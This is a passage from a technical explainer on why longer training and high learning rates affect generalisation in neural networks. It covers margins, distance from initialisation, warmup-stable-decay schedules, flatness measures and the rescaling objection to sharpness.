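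A second problem is that the slope of the logarithm in the theorem is the length of *ŵ*, which depends only on the data, whereas the slope in the experiments varied with batch size. Changing the learning rate and the normalisation brought the curves together. The barrier model fits this better, since noisier updates should cross a given barrier sooner.

### A loss with one weight

A classifier with a single weight shows how far the chain from time to distance to flatness can go without any benefit. Let the loss be

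$$L(w) = e^{-w}$$

and let the classifier answer "yes" to a positive input whenever *w* is above zero. Start at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The gradient is −*e*<sup>−*w*</sup>, so each update adds *e*<sup>−*w*</sup> to the weight, and after *t* updates

$$w(t) \approx \log(1+t), \qquad L''(w) = e^{-w} \approx \frac{1}{1+t}$$

The second derivative *L*″ is the curvature, the one-dimensional version of the Hessian.

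| Updates | Distance from the start | Curvature | Answer to a positive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | yes |

Squaring the number of updates doubles the distance and makes the loss a thousand times flatter. Plots of distance and curvature against time would exactly match the predictions of Hoffer and colleagues' account. But the classifier's predictions have been the same since the first update, so its test accuracy cannot have changed.

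Training can only increase the size of a single weight, but in a real network it can also change the direction of the weights. Growth that leaves the network's decisions unchanged still increases the distance travelled and can lower the curvature. A change in direction alters the decisions and may improve the margin. Total distance combines both effects, as does curvature at the end of training, so finding that longer runs travel further and end in flatter places does not show that the flatness made them more accurate.

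### Margins in deep networks

Later work has extended the maximum-margin result well beyond linear classifiers. Much of it concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by *λ* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *λ*. A network with *L* layers, ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero) and no constant terms is homogeneous, with power *L*.

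Proofs from 2020 cover an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a network trained this way gets every training example right, its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for maximising the margin. This does not guarantee the largest possible margin, because a nonlinear network can have many such points. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to training with random batches and to ReLU units, which have a kink at zero that parts of the earlier theory could not handle.

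Many practical networks are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that a slightly modified margin still increases steadily in networks that are close enough to homogeneous. The increase starts only once the training loss is small, below a threshold that depends on how far the network is from being exactly homogeneous.

These results offer a better-founded explanation than random barriers for why longer training helps, but the mechanism they describe begins after the network has fitted its training data. They also do not establish how much a larger margin helps. On real images, test accuracy may rise a lot or hardly at all as the margin on the training set improves, and in the last 3,600 epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, for example, validation error fell by only 0.2 points.

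The direction the weights take also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million epochs on a small artificial data set, and it did not approach the direction that gradient descent finds. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes a broader pattern in which different optimisers favour different margins. Adam tends to maximise a margin that divides by the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean length of all the weights. An earlier analysis found that Adam favours the ordinary Euclidean margin, but it relied on a small constant in Adam's formula that is typically negligible in practice. Training longer with Adam may therefore improve a different margin than training longer with SGD, even if both drive the loss towards zero.

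### Distance as a predictor of generalisation

If travelling further leads to better minima, networks that travel further should generalise better. Learning theorists have usually treated distance as harmful to generalisation instead. A network that stays close to its random starting point can represent fewer functions than one whose weights can move anywhere, so it has fewer ways to fit the training set by accident.

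Some experiments support the traditional view. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on images with some of the labels replaced by random ones. The more false labels there were, the further the weights had to travel to fit them all. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves a similar effect. Close to the starting point, gradient descent fits the correct labels but largely fails to fit the false ones, which it can fit only by moving much further. When labels are noisy, a large distance can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

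Nagarajan and Kolter also found that distance barely changed, or even fell, as networks got wider, so it looked like a promising explanation of why very wide networks don't overfit. But distance grew with the number of training examples, even when all the labels were correct, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which distance harms generalisation.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) followed this up by training a fully connected network on MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until it classified 99% of the training examples with a large margin in its raw outputs. The experiment varied the number of training examples, *m*.

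| Quantity | Growth with *m* | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | at least *m*<sup>0.4</sup> | 2.5 times as large |
| Test error | *m*<sup>−0.43</sup> | about 0.37 times as large |
| Theoretical limit on the error | at least *m*<sup>0.68</sup> | 4.8 times as large |

The limits in the last row come from two earlier papers. Leaving out some constants, they have the form

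$$\text{limit} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{m}} \left(\prod_{k} \lVert W_k \rVert_2\right) \times \text{dist}$$

where *γ* is the margin, *W<sub>k</sub>* is the matrix of weights in layer *k*, and "dist" is a version of the distance from initialisation. Read as advice, such a formula argues against training longer, because a longer journey weakens the guarantee. But these guarantees got weaker while the actual error fell, so they are a poor guide in this setting. (They behaved better with larger batches.) Distance also grew with *m* when the networks used a squared-error loss, which does not push the weights towards infinity, so the effect isn't merely a side effect of cross-entropy.

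More data plausibly causes both the greater distance and the lower error, so none of this shows that distance itself helps. Nagarajan and Kolter asked why training keeps distance independent of width and whether this is enough to explain generalisation. Both questions were still open in Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) provides the most relevant comparison across training settings. They varied seven settings with three values each, which gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and trained each network until its training loss reached about 0.01. They then compared how far the weights had travelled with the difference between training and test accuracy. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the network whose weights had travelled further always had the smaller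 difference, and +1 would mean the opposite.

| Setting that varied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.833 |
| Learning rate | −0.718 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 |
| Batch size | −0.317 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 |
| Width | −0.166 |
| Depth | +0.526 |
| All settings together | −0.263 |

Networks whose weights travelled further usually generalised better, except when the networks differed in depth. This favours Hoffer and colleagues over the traditional view. Jiang and colleagues still found this relationship when they looked only at networks trained without weight decay.

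The link between distance and generalisation is still only a correlation. A higher learning rate may make the weights travel further and also improve generalisation, without the distance itself helping. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing the distance helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two settings are known. In the least favourable case, it removed only about 1.3% of the uncertainty, while a copy of the true answer with a little noise added removed about 16%. Since every network stopped at about the same training loss, the experiment also provides little evidence on whether one network improves as it travels further.

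### How normalisation and weight decay distort distance

Distance can be misleading, partly because it can change even when the network's predictions barely change. With batch normalisation, the size of a layer's weights hardly affects the predictions. If such weights start with a length of 10 and shrink to 5 without changing direction, they have travelled a distance of 5 with almost no effect on what the network does.

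Normalisation also makes weights grow for a purely geometrical reason. Since changing their length does not affect the loss, the gradient has no component along them and must be at right angles to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, each plain SGD update with gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* then makes them longer:

$$\lVert w_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert w_t \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the weight vector, because the same step turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. If nothing else about the gradient changes, the length eventually grows as the fourth root of the number of updates, so doubling the length takes 16 times as many updates. This growth doesn't depend on barriers or margins. It is not logarithmic, so it cannot replace those two explanations, but it could account for part of the distance in any network with normalisation layers.

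Weight decay shrinks the weights, which counters their outward drift. Once the two effects balance, the weight vector stays at roughly the same length and mostly changes direction. When it is roughly at right angles to the initial weights, its distance from them levels off, even though its direction, and so the network's predictions, may still be changing.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, give an extreme case using networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of their weights. They prove that training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay produces the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially rising learning rate and a matching, changing weight decay. Measures that depend on weight size can differ between the two by orders of magnitude while test error is identical.

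Ordinary changes of optimiser can cause similar confusion. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and tracked the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. After the network reached 100% training accuracy, the path norm slowly fell under SGD with momentum and kept rising under Adam, although test error was similar. The path norm shares a weakness with the distance from initialisation, because both keep responding to the size of the weights after the classifier has largely stopped changing.

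This limits Hoffer and colleagues' suggestion of using distance to decide when to cut the learning rate. Within a single run with fixed normalisation and weight decay, a growing distance may be a useful sign that training is still making progress. With strong weight decay, the distance could level off too early, and without any, it could keep growing long after the extra training had stopped helping.

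## Staying longer at a high learning rate

Hoffer and colleagues' account implies that extra updates help mainly in the first phase of training, when the learning rate is high. Their main experiment could not test this because it lengthened every phase, not just the first. Later experiments kept the total length of training fixed and changed only how long the rate stayed high. More time at a high rate usually helped, but researchers disagree about why, and one of the main explanations does not involve flat minima.

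### Why accuracy jumps when the rate falls

A network trained at a constant high learning rate often seems to stop improving, then suddenly gains accuracy when the rate is cut. The simplest explanation is that noise had been hiding its progress.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a valley with steep hillsides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Their simplest example has two weights:

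$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,y^2 - x$$

Here *y* is the position across the valley, *γ* is the steepness of its sides, and *x* increases downstream. Noisy updates keep pushing the weights up the sides, so they bounce around *y* = 0 while *x* slowly grows. The speed downstream and the extra loss from bouncing are both proportional to the learning rate.

The figures in the table are made up. Both runs start where the loss at the river is 3.00 and make the same number of updates.

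| Learning rate | Loss at the river | Extra loss from bouncing | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.950 | 0.100 | 3.050 |
| A tenth as high | 2.995 | 0.010 | 3.005 |
| High, then cut to a tenth | 2.950 | 0.010 | 2.960 |

Before the cut, the high-rate run looks worse, although it has gone ten times as far downstream. Its progress of 0.05 is also easy to miss among the fluctuations from bouncing, so its curve can look flat.

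*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) tested several ways of lowering the learning rate at the end of training. Validation perplexity closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve, as expected if the extra loss depends on the current rate.

A sudden drop in loss is not evidence that the weights have reached a better kind of minimum. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reproduces the drop with convex losses, which have no separate basins. In its calculations, the drop is clear only if the gradients do not shrink to zero during training.

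Researchers also can't tell much from the jump about how long the high rate was useful. To find out, they have to cut the rate at different times and compare the final networks.

### Testing the length of the high-rate phase

Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of staying longer at a high learning rate in *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and then splitting the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001. Accuracy and loss are averages over four runs, and sharpness is an average over 50.

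| Epochs at 0.1 | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% | 0.0017 | 10.56 |
| 30 | 94.81% | 0.0017 | 5.43 |
| 40 | 94.91% | 0.0018 | – |
| 60 | 95.01% | 0.0018 | 3.86 |
| 80 | 95.05% | 0.0019 | – |
| 100 | 95.10% | 0.0021 | 3.54 |

Sharpness here is Keskar and colleagues' score, computed with a box a tenth as wide and a longer search for the worst point, so the values can't be compared with the earlier ones. A second measure, based on the Fisher information matrix, also fell, though only from 0.051 to 0.042.

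Every run had the same number of epochs, so the accuracy gain must come from how the runs divided their time between learning rates. Runs with longer high-rate phases ended with slightly higher training loss, so a better fit to the training set does not explain the gain.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss stopped falling visibly after about 50 epochs. Continuing from 60 to 100 epochs added 0.09 points, less than the typical variation between runs of about 0.14. Most of the 0.76-point gain had come earlier. There may have been some progress while the loss looked flat, but very little on this network.

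### Are wide minima rare?

Iyer and colleagues explain the result with the hypothesis that wide minima are much rarer than narrow ones, which they call the wide-minima density hypothesis. Like Keskar and colleagues, they assume that the weights escape more easily from narrow minima than from wide ones, and they add that a high learning rate speeds up the escape. If wide minima are rare, weights that escape from one narrow minimum will usually land in another, and may need a long search to find a wide one.

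This predicts that a few short searches will succeed by luck. Of 50 runs with only 30 epochs at the high rate, one reached 95.24%, above the 95.10% average for 100 epochs. Ordinary variation could also explain this. With a mean of 94.81% and a standard deviation of 0.15, about one run in 50 should exceed 95.10%, and the best of 50 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95.24%.

As the high-rate phase grew longer, sharpness tended to fall and varied less across the 50 runs. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the weights moved gradually into flatter regions, without the runs having to find a rare minimum. If runs find wide minima by luck, short runs should split into two groups, those that have found one and those that have not.

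A higher learning rate should also shorten the search. The best length for the high-rate phase was 120 epochs at a rate of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and 30 at 0.15. These figures fit the prediction, but each was picked from several lengths that gave similar results, with only three runs each.

Their experiment with a very low rate is more informative. They trained the network at 0.001 for 10,000 epochs, 50 times as many as the standard run, and it reached only 93.9% accuracy, 1.2 points lower than the standard run. It even did worse than the 200-epoch runs that started at 0.01.

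This is strong evidence that the number of updates isn't a sufficient explanation. It also counts against the idea that only the sum of the learning rates matters, because the rates summed over epochs are nearly equal, at 10 for the very long training run and 10.55 for the standard one. Random movement depends on the squares of the rates, so if the gradients were equally noisy and nothing else held the weights back, random movement would have carried the weights only about a tenth as far in the very long training run as in the standard one.

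The middle learning rate, 0.01, also needed time. With 100 epochs at 0.1 and 10 at 0.01, accuracy was 94.78%, about the same as with 30 epochs at 0.1 and 85 at 0.01. Lengthening the middle phase to 50 epochs raised accuracy to 95.10%, while sharpness fell from 5.48 to 3.54. Iyer and colleagues see this as the same search on a finer scale. But training loss also fell by a third, so the runs with a short middle phase may simply have been less well trained.

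The Knee schedule applies this idea by holding the learning rate constant and then lowering it linearly to zero. On ImageNet, it reached 75.92% accuracy in 50 epochs, matching the 75.87% that a standard stepped schedule reached in 90. But a linear decay with no constant phase reached 75.82% in 50 epochs, so the constant phase accounted for almost none of the reduction in epochs.

The constant phase mattered more for translation from English to German. After 30 epochs, the Knee schedule scored 27.28 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while straight-line decay scored 26.77. Straight-line decay needed 70 epochs to catch up. On a smaller German-to-English task, extending the constant phase from 5 to 40 of 50 epochs raised BLEU from 34.93 to 35.53. Training perplexity also fell, from 3.29 to 3.00, so at least part of the gain came from fitting the training data better.

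### The best rate for a longer run

If a high learning rate only sped up training, a much longer run could use a much lower rate. Smith and colleagues tested this with their Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using batches of 64 and runs of 50 to 6,400 epochs. Each run kept its initial rate for the first half, then halved it ten times at equal intervals. For each run length, they found the initial rate that gave the lowest training loss and the one that gave the highest test accuracy.

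Over this 128-fold increase in training length, the best learning rate for training loss fell by a factor of 16. The best rate for test accuracy only halved, and without batch normalisation it did not fall at all. With batch normalisation, the longest runs therefore reached their best test accuracy with 3,200 epochs at half the best rate for the first 25 epochs of the shortest runs.

This suggests that a high learning rate helps generalisation in a way that extra updates at a lower rate cannot replace. Smith and colleagues attribute this benefit to gradient noise, and argue that there is a best temperature early in training, however long the run.

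Their first experiment tied the final learning rate to the initial one, so they repeated it with the two tuned separately. As they extended training beyond 400 epochs, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant, while the best final rate kept falling. The settings that maximised test accuracy always started at a higher rate and ended at a lower one than those that minimised training loss.

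Staying longer at a high learning rate does not always help. Accuracy eventually levelled off, and without batch normalisation it began to fall after 400 epochs. In these experiments, the right initial rate still mattered long after extra time had stopped helping.

### The order in which patterns are learned

Li, Wei and Ma (2019) argue in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that the learning rate changes which patterns a network learns first, and that this order affects what it learns later. Their explanation does not depend on flat minima.

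They consider data with two kinds of pattern. In the simple kind, a linear rule can separate the classes, but the pattern is noisy, so the network needs many examples to find the right rule. The intricate kind needs a nonlinear rule, but it varies so little that the network can memorise it from a few examples. In their illustration, 20% of the examples contain only the simple pattern, 20% only the intricate one, and 60% both.

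At a low learning rate, the network quickly memorises the intricate pattern. It can then correctly classify the 60% of examples that have both patterns, so they produce almost no gradient and it learns little about the simple pattern from them. The remaining 20% are too few to learn it from.

At a high learning rate, noise keeps changing which units are active. The intricate pattern needs a precise arrangement of active units, so the network cannot retain it. The network first learns the simple pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it. Once the rate falls, it learns the intricate pattern from the 20% that contain only that pattern. A second explanation for the jump in accuracy is therefore that the lower rate lets the network fit the intricate pattern.

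Li, Wei and Ma prove the effect for a two-layer network with random noise added to each update. If a small share *p* of the examples contains only the simple pattern, a network trained at a low rate has a test error at least proportional to *p*. Starting at a high rate reduces the error by a further factor of roughly √*p*. The proof requires a loss with many possible end points, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum and the order of learning could not affect the final network.

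They then created a similar situation with real images by adding 7-by-7-pixel patches to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% consisted only of a patch, and 64% had both. The low-rate network learned the patches almost at once, while the high-rate one did not learn them until its rate fell at epoch 30. The low-rate network scored about 70% on unmodified images, compared with about 83% when trained on the original data set.

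The experiment shows that the order of learning can matter a great deal when a data set contains an easily memorised shortcut, but not how much of the benefit on ordinary photographs comes from this effect.

### What would separate the explanations

Li, Wei and Ma trained a network at a low learning rate with random noise added before its activation layers, and reduced the noise during training. The noise raised validation accuracy by 4.72 points. They predicted this gain, but noise should also help if it pushes the weights out of narrow minima or if training has a best temperature, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

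*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that initial learning rates slightly above the level at which training converges led both to a region of solutions that generalise well and to a sparse set of useful features. Lower rates led to neither, and much higher ones damaged the features. Because geometry and learned features changed together, either could be the cause, so finding flatter minima after a high-rate phase does not show that flatness caused the better generalisation.

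Better tests would change one while holding the other fixed:

- **Change the order without changing the rate.** Researchers could withhold the easily memorised patterns until late in a low-rate run. If learning order is the cause, the network should catch up in accuracy even if its minimum stays sharp.
- **Change the sharpness without changing the order.** They could push a low-rate run towards flatter regions while checking that it still learns the same examples first. If width is the cause, accuracy should rise.
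- **Compare runs with identical schedules.** If width matters, the flatter runs should also be the more accurate ones. Average sharpness and average accuracy across different schedules cannot show this, because the schedule affects both.

The simplest version of the river-valley account explains why lowering the learning rate reveals progress, but not why a high rate improves generalisation. In this version, distance downstream depends on the sum of the learning rates, so Iyer and colleagues' 10,000-epoch run should have gone about as far as the standard one, but it still did worse on test data.

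### Constant-then-decay schedules for language models

Many language models now train on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls near the end. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) lists systems from DeepSeek and Kimi as examples. The schedule's main attraction is that developers don't have to fix the length of the run in advance. They can continue the constant phase indefinitely and add a short decay whenever they want a finished model, whereas the older cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve that depends on the planned length.

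The loss usually stays high during the constant phase and drops during the decay, but developers often change other things at the same time. *Agaram 2.5B*, a 2026 report on a Tamil language model, notes that its drop coincided with a new data mix and longer context, so one cannot tell from the loss curve how much the lower rate contributed. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) used the same data in both phases and still found considerable gains during the decay.

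Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between its weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley. They then repeated the last 5 billion tokens of training with a falling rate, and the loss declined smoothly along the line.

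If bouncing hides progress, averaging the weights from several points in the constant phase should reveal it without any decay, because the sideways movements partly cancel. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) averaged recent checkpoints while training a large language model. The averages scored better than the individual checkpoints, and the difference narrowed once the rate began to fall. *WSM* (2025) found that combining averaging with decay gave no improvement over using one of them, which suggests that both remove the same noise.

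*AMUSE* (2026) describes earlier experiments that further support this by splitting each update into parts. Updates restricted to the few sharpest directions could not reduce the training loss adequately, while updates in the remaining, flatter directions still could.

How long the decay should last is less clear. Wen and colleagues found that the exact length hardly mattered as long as it was near 10% of the run. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training loss of 3.125 with a 20% decay, the same as with a cosine schedule. With a 10% decay the loss was 3.234, worse than the 3.188 with no decay. All the paper's figures are multiples of 1/64, probably because of low-precision rounding, so small differences between them mean little.

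Wen and colleagues also connect the valley to the order of learning. In a toy language of cities and the names of their residents, the curvature of the loss for a city depends on how unpredictable its names are:

$$\text{curvature} = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of residents with name *j*. A city where 99% share a name has a curvature of about 0.02, and one split evenly between two names has 0.5. The constant phase learns the predictable names, which form the river, and the decay improves the probabilities for the unpredictable ones.

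This is almost the reverse of the order that Li, Wei and Ma describe, in which clean patterns come last. Noise means uncertainty about the right answer in one account and variation in the input in the other. Still, "a high rate learns the easy things first" is too vague to describe both accounts.

Comparing schedules also shows that low loss and flatness do not always go together. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models with one billion and eight billion weights, with and without a final learning-rate decay. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions at a range of learning rates. The table compares the constant schedule with the best decaying schedule on each measure.

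| Model | Validation loss after pre-training | Test average before fine-tuning | Test average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

For the smaller model, they also measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Models whose learning rate had decayed were two to three times as sharp as the one with a constant rate, yet predicted new text better. Flatness therefore cannot explain why the decay lowers the validation loss.

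Staying longer at a high learning rate may still help a model adapt to later training. Across the schedules for the smaller model, sharper models did worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also link learning-rate decay to greater sharpness, and greater sharpness to a larger loss of general abilities during fine-tuning. They found that a lower fine-tuning rate preserved more of those abilities at the same fine-tuning loss, so the best time to stay at a high rate may depend on whether the aim is to train a model from scratch or to preserve what it has already learned.

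## What flatness means and how rescaling changes it

In the experiments so far, sharpness has meant Keskar and colleagues' box score, the largest Hessian eigenvalue or the sum of the eigenvalues. These measures can disagree about which of two minima is flatter. More seriously, all three can change enormously while the network's predictions stay exactly the same.

### Five measures

The table defines the measures for weights *w* at a minimum, where the Hessian has eigenvalues *λ*<sub>1</sub>, *λ*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The last column assumes the loss is nearly quadratic around *w*.

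| Measure | Definition | Value for a quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | curvature in the steepest direction | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
| Trace | sum of the eigenvalues | $\sum_i \lambda_i$ |
| Worst-case sharpness | largest rise in loss within a distance *ρ* | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$ |
| Average-case sharpness | mean rise in loss when every weight gets random noise with standard deviation *σ* | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\sum_i \lambda_i$ |
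| Volume | size of the connected region around *w* where the loss rises by less than a tolerance *ε* | proportional to $\prod_i \lambda_i^{-1/2}$ |

Keskar and colleagues' score is a worst-case sharpness that uses a box instead of a ball.

Two made-up minima with 1,000 weights each show how far the measures can disagree. Minimum A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of 0.01. At minimum B, all 1,000 eigenvalues are 1.

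| Measure | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 110 | 1,000 |
| Worst rise at a distance of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Average rise for random moves of about 0.1 | 0.00055 | 0.005 |
| Volume, relative to B | 10<sup>998</sup> | 1 |

B is a hundred times flatter in the worst case, but A is about nine times flatter on average and has a far larger volume. Trained networks look more like A. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) describe a few very large eigenvalues, many medium-sized ones and a long tail near zero. They argue that the trace mainly reflects the medium-sized ones, while the largest eigenvalue leaves out all the others.

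### Why flatness might help

The original argument is about description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, point out that a sharp minimum requires precise weights, while rough values will do at a flat one. They draw a box around the weights in which the error stays tolerable. If weight *i* can move by Δ<sub>*i*</sub> in either direction, describing all the weights takes about

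$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i \ \text{ bits}$$

Describing a weight between −1 and 1 takes two bits at a tolerance of 1/4 and ten bits at a tolerance of 1/1,024. At most 2<sup>*k*</sup> networks have descriptions of *k* bits, so a network with a shorter description is less likely to fit the training set by luck. The 1997 journal article *Flat Minima* defines a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant, and links it to simple networks and low expected overfitting.

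They also built a training method that minimises *B* along with the error, and tried it on 200 noisy points. The best possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten flat-minimum networks by at most 0.25. Ordinary training kept changing the weights to fit the outliers. But the new method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the experiment does not show whether the lower error came from flatness or from the network's smaller size.

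A box fits real networks poorly, because combinations of weights can often change together without any effect. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends the description-length argument to such cases using the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) gives a related guarantee for weights drawn at random with a preference for low training loss. This guarantee improves when a large volume of weights fits the data about as well as the drawn weights, or better.

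PAC-Bayes theory offers another argument, based on tolerance to noise. It limits the test loss of a network whose weights carry random noise *ν*. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the limit for *m* training examples as

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{test}}(w+\nu)] \le L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(w+\nu)] - L(w)}_{\text{average-case sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2m}{q}\right)}$$

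which holds with probability at least 1 − *q*. Raising the noise level *σ* shrinks the last term but usually increases the sharpness term. A flat minimum allows more noise before the loss rises, which gives a better guarantee.

The size of the weights matters as much as the flatness. If the weights double in length, the last term grows unless *σ* doubles too. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore conclude that sharpness cannot control generalisation by itself and needs to be combined with a measure of weight size.

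In this simple form, the limit is also very loose. With 50,000 examples, weights of length 20 and *q* = 0.01, the last term is 2.5 at *σ* = 0.1, which makes the limit useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. At *σ* = 1 the term falls to 0.26, but in a network with a million weights, the noise would be about 50 times as long as the weight vector. The argument gives a reason to expect flatness to help, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

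### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of flatness depend on something that has no effect on generalisation. Their argument has three premises:

1. If the input to a ReLU unit is multiplied by a positive number *c*, its output is multiplied by *c* too.
2. Multiplying one layer's weights by *c* and dividing the next layer's by *c* therefore leaves the output unchanged for every possible input. Test accuracy cannot change either.
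3. The curvature does change. Second derivatives within the first of these layers shrink by a factor of *c*², and those within the second grow by *c*².

It follows that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue and trace are as large as one likes.

A network with two weights is enough to see this. It multiplies its input by *x* and then by *y*, and its one training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1. For positive weights, a ReLU between the two steps makes no difference. The loss is

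$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(xy-1)^2$$

Every point with *xy* = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} y^2 & 1 \\ 1 & x^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0 and *x*² + *y*², so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are equal.

| Weights (*x*, *y*) | Trace | Worst rise at a distance of 0.1 | Average rise, noise of 0.1 per weight |
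|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| (4, 1/4) | 16.1 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| (100, 1/100) | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

The same function can have a trace of 2 or 10,000, depending on its weights. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that once a network fits its data exactly under squared loss, the trace is the average squared length of the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. At (100, 1/100), the trace is large because the output is extremely sensitive to *y*.

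Volume fails as a measure of flatness for a different reason. The region where *xy* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 has infinite area, because the valley narrows too slowly as it stretches out. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume unless one of the layers is all zeros, so every useful minimum is equally flat by this measure.

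They also show that Keskar and colleagues' box does not stop rescaling from making a minimum look sharp. If one layer's weights are shrunk far enough while the next layer's are enlarged, the box includes a point where all the shrunken layer's weights are zero. At that point the network gives the same answer to every input, so the worst loss in the box is at least that of the best constant guess. They could not find the same flaw in the version of the score that searches only random directions.

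Larger networks can be rescaled in many more ways. Each hidden unit can have its own *c*, so a layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 independent rescalings (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, 2026).

Dinh and colleagues also object more broadly that the coordinates used to describe a network are arbitrary, and that changing them can make any given minimum look sharper or flatter. With normalisation layers, for example, doubling a layer's weights cuts the loss's curvature in those weights to a quarter without changing the predictions.

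### What the objection leaves standing

Moving from (4, 1/4) to (1, 1) makes the minimum flatter but cannot improve test accuracy, because the function stays the same. Flatness, as these measures define it, therefore does not by itself cause good generalisation.

The rescaling argument does not refute a correlation between flatness and generalisation among the solutions that training finds, because training may never reach the unbalanced ones. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps *x*² − *y*² constant, so two weights that start positive, small and nearly equal end near (1, 1). Training would reach (4, 1/4) only from a very unbalanced start. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

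Weight decay makes lopsided solutions even less likely. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) argues that the rescaling argument does not hold with weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty on large weights even when it leaves the predictions unchanged. In the two-weight example, the penalty is proportional to *x*² + *y*², which is also the trace, so weight decay favours the flattest of the equivalent solutions.

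A high learning rate has a similar effect. At a rate of 0.2, gradient descent is unstable wherever the largest eigenvalue is above 10, so it could not settle at (4, 1/4) but could settle at (1, 1). Moving from the first point to the second would reduce sharpness eightfold without improving accuracy. So when sharpness falls during training, some or all of the fall may be due to rescaling.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

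One remedy is to measure changes to the weights in proportion to their size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness, which in its simplest form is

$$\max_{\sum_i (\delta_i/w_i)^2 \,\le\, \rho^2} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

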